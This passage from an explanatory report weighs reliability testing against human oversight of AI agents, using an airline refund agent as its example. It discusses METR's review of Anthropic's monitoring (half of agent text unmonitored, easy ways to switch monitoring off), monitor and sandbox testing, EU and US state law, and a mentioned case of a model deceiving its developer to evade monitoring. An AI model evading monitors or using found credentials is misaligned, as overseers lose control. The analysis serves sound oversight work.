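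AISI still considers monitoring useful and thinks other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. Its results are a strong argument against relying on visible reasoning as the only safeguard. They matter less for the airline's payment cap, which works the same whether or not the agent writes down its plans.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An outside review of Anthropic shows that a low risk estimate may depend little on monitoring. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models' pursuit of aims that people didn't intend.

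Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

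The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but METR states that Anthropic removed nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

If risk is low mainly because a model has limited capability, that reassurance weakens with each more capable model. But the airline uses tools and permissions to limit what the refund agent can do, and those limits can stay the same when the model improves, as long as the airline doesn't give it more access.

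According to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that examined Anthropic's report, about half of the text that Anthropic's internal agents process passes through a monitor. A second stage filters out false alarms and sends about 50 runs a week to human reviewers. This keeps the human work manageable, but a monitor that catches 90% of the harm in the text it covers would catch only 45% of all harm if half of it occurred elsewhere. There were also simple ways to switch the monitoring system off. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat the system and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic had fixed.

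### Testing the monitors and sandboxes

Somebody found those weaknesses by testing the monitoring system as thoroughly as developers test models. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to do this from inside AI companies, and Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. The evaluators would check, among other things, whether monitors cover every internal use of agents, whether they would detect an agent operating without authorisation, and whether there is good reason to trust the monitors themselves. The proposal does not cover sandboxes or blocking, which need separate tests.

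An airline could adapt much of its reliability evaluation to test its monitoring. It could submit the same suspicious refund to the monitor five times and see whether the result changes, or reword the agent's messages and compare the miss rates. It should also make the monitor time out on purpose. If the agent keeps issuing refunds while the monitor is down, a brief fault leaves the airline unprotected without anyone noticing. An unannounced test alarm at 3 a.m. would show how long staff take to suspend the agent.

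To test the sandbox, an engineer can log in with the agent's credentials and try to delete a test booking, then search the agent's files for other passwords or tokens. At PocketOS, such a search might have found the token before the agent did. Staff should also restore a backup from time to time to check that they can. Like the agent's own tests, all these tests need repeating when the tools or permissions change.

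A monitor can be tested with far fewer examples than the agent it watches. If it catches all of about 300 planted harmful refunds of a certain kind, the airline can conclude by the rule of three that it misses fewer than 1% of that kind, whereas testing the agent takes hundreds of thousands of clean refunds. But the monitor's test does not cover kinds of fraud that no tester thought to plant.

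## What laws require and who answers for failures

Even if an airline's tests, caps and alarms all work, the law may require it to keep people in charge of an agent or to pay for the agent's mistakes. The European Union's AI Act makes testing, human oversight and monitoring separate duties. Its strictest rules cover only "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit. They would usually cover an agent that ranked applicants for cabin crew jobs, but probably not one that handled refunds.

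### The EU AI Act

The Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If the airline bought its recruitment agent from a software company, the software company would be the provider and the airline the deployer.

Under *Article 9* of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must test it before release, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. This comes close to making release depend on a reliability evaluation, but the tests are part of a risk management process that must continue for as long as the system exists and take account of data from live use. The provider must also reduce risks through the system's design as far as technically feasible, and add controls where appropriate for those it can't eliminate.

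*Article 15* requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. It covers two of Princeton's four dimensions, consistency and robustness, as well as deliberate attacks, which Princeton's metrics leave out. Neither article sets a pass mark. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but until these exist, two providers could choose very different thresholds for the same kind of agent.

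*Article 14* is the clearest evidence that testing can't replace oversight under the Act. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, particularly to deal with risks that "persist despite" the other requirements. Those requirements include testing, so a good test result doesn't remove the duty. A provider with strong evidence could reasonably argue for less oversight, because the oversight measures must be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

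Article 14 doesn't generally require people to approve each action either. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. The article requires people to confirm each result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. There, at least two competent people must separately confirm a result before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A recruiter who could reverse the agent's rankings and stop it might therefore satisfy the article without approving every ranking.

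Deployers' duties are in *Article 26*, and providers' monitoring duties are in *Article 72*. Together, the five articles divide the work like this:

| Practice | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test before release and declare the system's accuracy | Follow the instructions for use, and supply suitable input data where it controls them |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so |
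| Monitoring | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime | Monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months |
| Response | Use the data to reassess risks and compliance | Suspend the system if there is reason to think it may present a risk, as the Act defines it, and report this and any serious incident |

These rules list what overseers must be able to do but fail to specify how often they must succeed. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks barely address whether people can realistically meet such requirements at each decision. Article 9 may offer a remedy, because the provider's tests must show that the system complies with the other requirements, including Article 14. A strict regulator could take this to mean that providers should plant bad rankings and measure how many the recruiters catch. But the article doesn't explicitly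 require this or set a maximum miss rate.

#### When the rules apply

Most of these duties don't bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed Articles 9, 14, 15 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The EU gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

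Article 72 formally began to apply in August 2026 because the amendments did not postpone its chapter. It has probably had little practical effect so far, because the amendments did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system. They also replaced a planned binding template for monitoring plans with guidance, due by 2 September 2027. Providers still have to maintain a monitoring system and a plan, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out.

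Systems already in use when the rules begin to apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. An airline that introduced a recruitment agent in November 2027 could avoid the rules by not making such changes. Few companies will want to use the same model for years, so updates should eventually bring most agents under the Act if regulators treat a new model as a significant design change.

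### State laws on frontier developers

The main US state laws on advanced AI apply to the companies that train the models, and an airline that rents a model has no duties under them. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the California law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement.

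New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's are capped at $1 million per violation. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

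*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Developers*, by Pozza, Scott and White, and *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, by Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), give New York's deadlines for reporting incidents. *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, by Illinois Senate Republicans (2026), gives those for Illinois.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
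|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |

None of these laws requires a person to approve an agent's individual actions. They concern company frameworks, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits.

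These laws also deal with disasters far larger than a wrong refund. In California, a catastrophic risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The loss of PocketOS's database was far below these thresholds. Part of the definition directly concerns agents, since it covers a model that carries out a cyberattack or commits a crime such as theft "with no meaningful human oversight". Developers must also report some incidents in which nobody has been harmed, such as when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

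Under California's law, test results can determine what other precautions a developer takes. The developer must describe in its framework how it applies safeguards "based on the results" of its assessments, so a model that tests as less dangerous may get weaker safeguards. But the developer must still report incidents, however good the results.

The law firm Akerman argues that California and New York have no clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. Illinois's audits are meant to provide one. They should make it harder for a company to promise monitoring and then neglect it, but a company could still pass by promising little and doing only what it promised. Confirming that a developer ran its planned tests also doesn't show that the tests were good enough.

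### The comparison with aviation

Rabanser and colleagues use aviation as a model for deciding when an agent is reliable enough for release. But aviation oversight continues after certification. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), approves an aircraft's design before the aircraft enters service. Airlines must then maintain and inspect each aircraft for as long as it flies, and the manufacturer must report certain failures, usually within 24 hours of confirming them. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive that legally requires operators to correct it, and a separate agency investigates accidents.

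The Boeing 737 MAX shows why these later duties are necessary. The FAA certified it in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led flight control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Regulators grounded the aircraft, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020.

The case also shows the risk of relying on human oversight. Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly. US accident investigators found in 2019 that the company had not simulated the sensor failure with all the cockpit alarms it would set off. An airline makes a similar assumption if it accepts modest reliability scores because it expects a clerk to catch the errors. It should test the clerk and the agent together, under the workload the clerk will have.

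The comparison with aircraft is weaker for agents that change often. An aircraft design can stay in service for decades, so evidence accumulates over millions of flights, and major design changes need new approval. If the airline replaces its agent's model every 90 days and treats each new model as a major change, it will spend much of its time seeking approval. A supplier can also update a model remotely without the airline knowing, whereas an operator would notice if its aircraft's engines were replaced. Agent failures are easier to miss than crashes, because a traveller who wrongly receives a voucher instead of a refund may never complain.

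But agents are easier to test and roll back than aircraft. The airline can replay thousands of past requests through a new version overnight and restore the old version within minutes if something goes wrong. A regulator could certify the procedure for updating an agent instead of every update. The airline would have to pass fixed tests, release each version to a small share of travellers, and record which version caused each incident. This would keep aviation's combination of approval and follow-up without requiring years of evidence about one version, though it would not prove that catastrophic failures are extremely rare.

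### What a perfect score would leave unsettled

So far, the main reason for human oversight has been to catch errors. Some supporters also value it because someone must have the authority to make a decision, take responsibility for it and hear appeals against it. These needs would remain even if an AI agent had a perfect test score.

#### Who pays for the agent's mistakes

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, concerned an ordinary customer service chatbot. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to another page on the website, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought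 full-price tickets, flew, applied and got no refund.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected the argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason why a customer should trust one page more than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

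This was a small claim, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. But under its reasoning, Air Canada was liable whether or not an employee had approved the chatbot's answer. That counts against the idea that a company needs a person in the loop so that someone is responsible.

Reliability tests might still affect who bears the loss. The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A company with thorough tests and regular checks would have a better argument that it had taken such care. If a court accepted that argument, a traveller misled by a rare wrong answer might get nothing. An airline could avoid this unfairness by promising to honour whatever its agent tells travellers, up to a set amount.

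#### Appeals and legitimacy

An agent that always gives the expected answer can still treat a traveller wrongly if the airline's records are wrong. For example, the booking system might show that she took her outbound flight when she was in hospital that day. The refund policy forbids cancelling a partly used ticket, so the agent correctly refuses to cancel hers. A test that takes the booking record as true would count the refusal as a success. The traveller needs someone who can look at her hospital papers and correct the record.

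This is a good argument for human appeals but a poor one for having clerks approve every refund in advance. If the agent refuses 300 of the 2,000 daily requests and one in ten of the refused travellers appeals, clerks have 30 cases to review. At ten minutes each, the appeals take five hours a day, compared with about 67 hours for reviewing every request. The clerks must be able to reverse the agent's decision, and they should see the traveller's evidence before the agent's explanation.

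Appeals help only people who know something has gone wrong and have time to pursue it. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chat and was willing to go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, but most people wouldn't. The airline therefore still needs to check random samples of chats and keep its records long enough. The tribunal decided the case about 15 months after the chat, so an airline that deleted its logs after six months might have had nothing left to check.

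Legitimacy, or having the right person or institution make the decision, matters more in some settings than in others. A defendant may reasonably object to a machine choosing a prison sentence even if it makes fewer mistakes than judges, because a judge has the legal authority to decide and must give reasons. EU data protection law reflects a similar concern. It often lets people demand human intervention and contest the result when companies make certain significant decisions about them entirely by automated means.

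A traveller seeking a $200 refund under a published policy probably cares more about getting the money quickly than about who approves it. Regulators have also accepted some medical decisions without a specialist's review, as when the FDA authorised autonomous eye screening. Legitimacy is therefore little reason to keep a clerk for routine refunds, but it is a reason to have people write the refund policy and answer for it.

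### When a human overseer becomes a scapegoat

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse if the overseer has no real control. Green examined 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by algorithms, some stressed officials' freedom to overrule an algorithm, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies call for.

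Green also objects that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. The agency then has less reason to ask whether it should use the algorithm at all, and can blame the official when something goes wrong.

Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver, the human operator nearest to a failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

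The refund clerk could easily end up in the same position. If she has to approve 400 refunds in an eight-hour shift, she has 72 seconds for each. When a fraudulent claim gets through, the log contains her name but not that of the manager who set her workload. Travellers could normally still claim from the airline, because employers are generally legally liable for mistakes their staff make at work. But the clerk could lose her job over a decision she had no realistic chance of getting right.

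Mitchell and colleagues, who want to keep human oversight, accept much of this criticism. They write that the burden currently falls almost entirely on users, and that developers and the companies that deploy agents should share it. The EU's rules partly achieve this by requiring providers to design for oversight and deployers to give overseers authority and support. However, a company could formally comply by training a clerk and giving her a stop button, but still leave her too little time to notice when she should press it.

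#### Green's alternative

Green proposes replacing reliance on individual overseers with institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to explain why the algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

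The proposal would prevent an agency from adding a reviewer merely to make a poor system acceptable. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, which would be evidence against a plan to rely on routine human approval. The proposal would also require evidence for claims that an automated check can take over.

One objection is that approval before adoption can't detect failures that appear later or give individuals a way to appeal, so agencies would still need monitoring and people with the power to reverse decisions. Public review of every new model version would also be too slow. Reviewers could instead approve the agent's purpose, permissions and the tests each version must pass, and reconsider if any of these changed.

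Green's proposal is also harder to apply to private companies. Citizens have a claim to decide how their government uses its power over them, but people don't generally expect to vote on an airline's refund software. A company could adopt the rest of the proposal by having someone outside the refund department review the evidence and refuse approval if necessary. Where an agent can affect people's jobs or credit, a regulator could review the evidence more independently.

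Defenders of human oversight could fairly reply that Green's evidence counts only against badly designed oversight. Green's proposal allows human review that has been shown to work, but whoever wants to rely on it has to provide the proof. For the refund agent, the airline would have to measure how often its clerks miss errors at their normal workload before it counted them as a safeguard. It should also record who set that workload and who gave the agent its permissions, so that investigators don't look only at the clerk.
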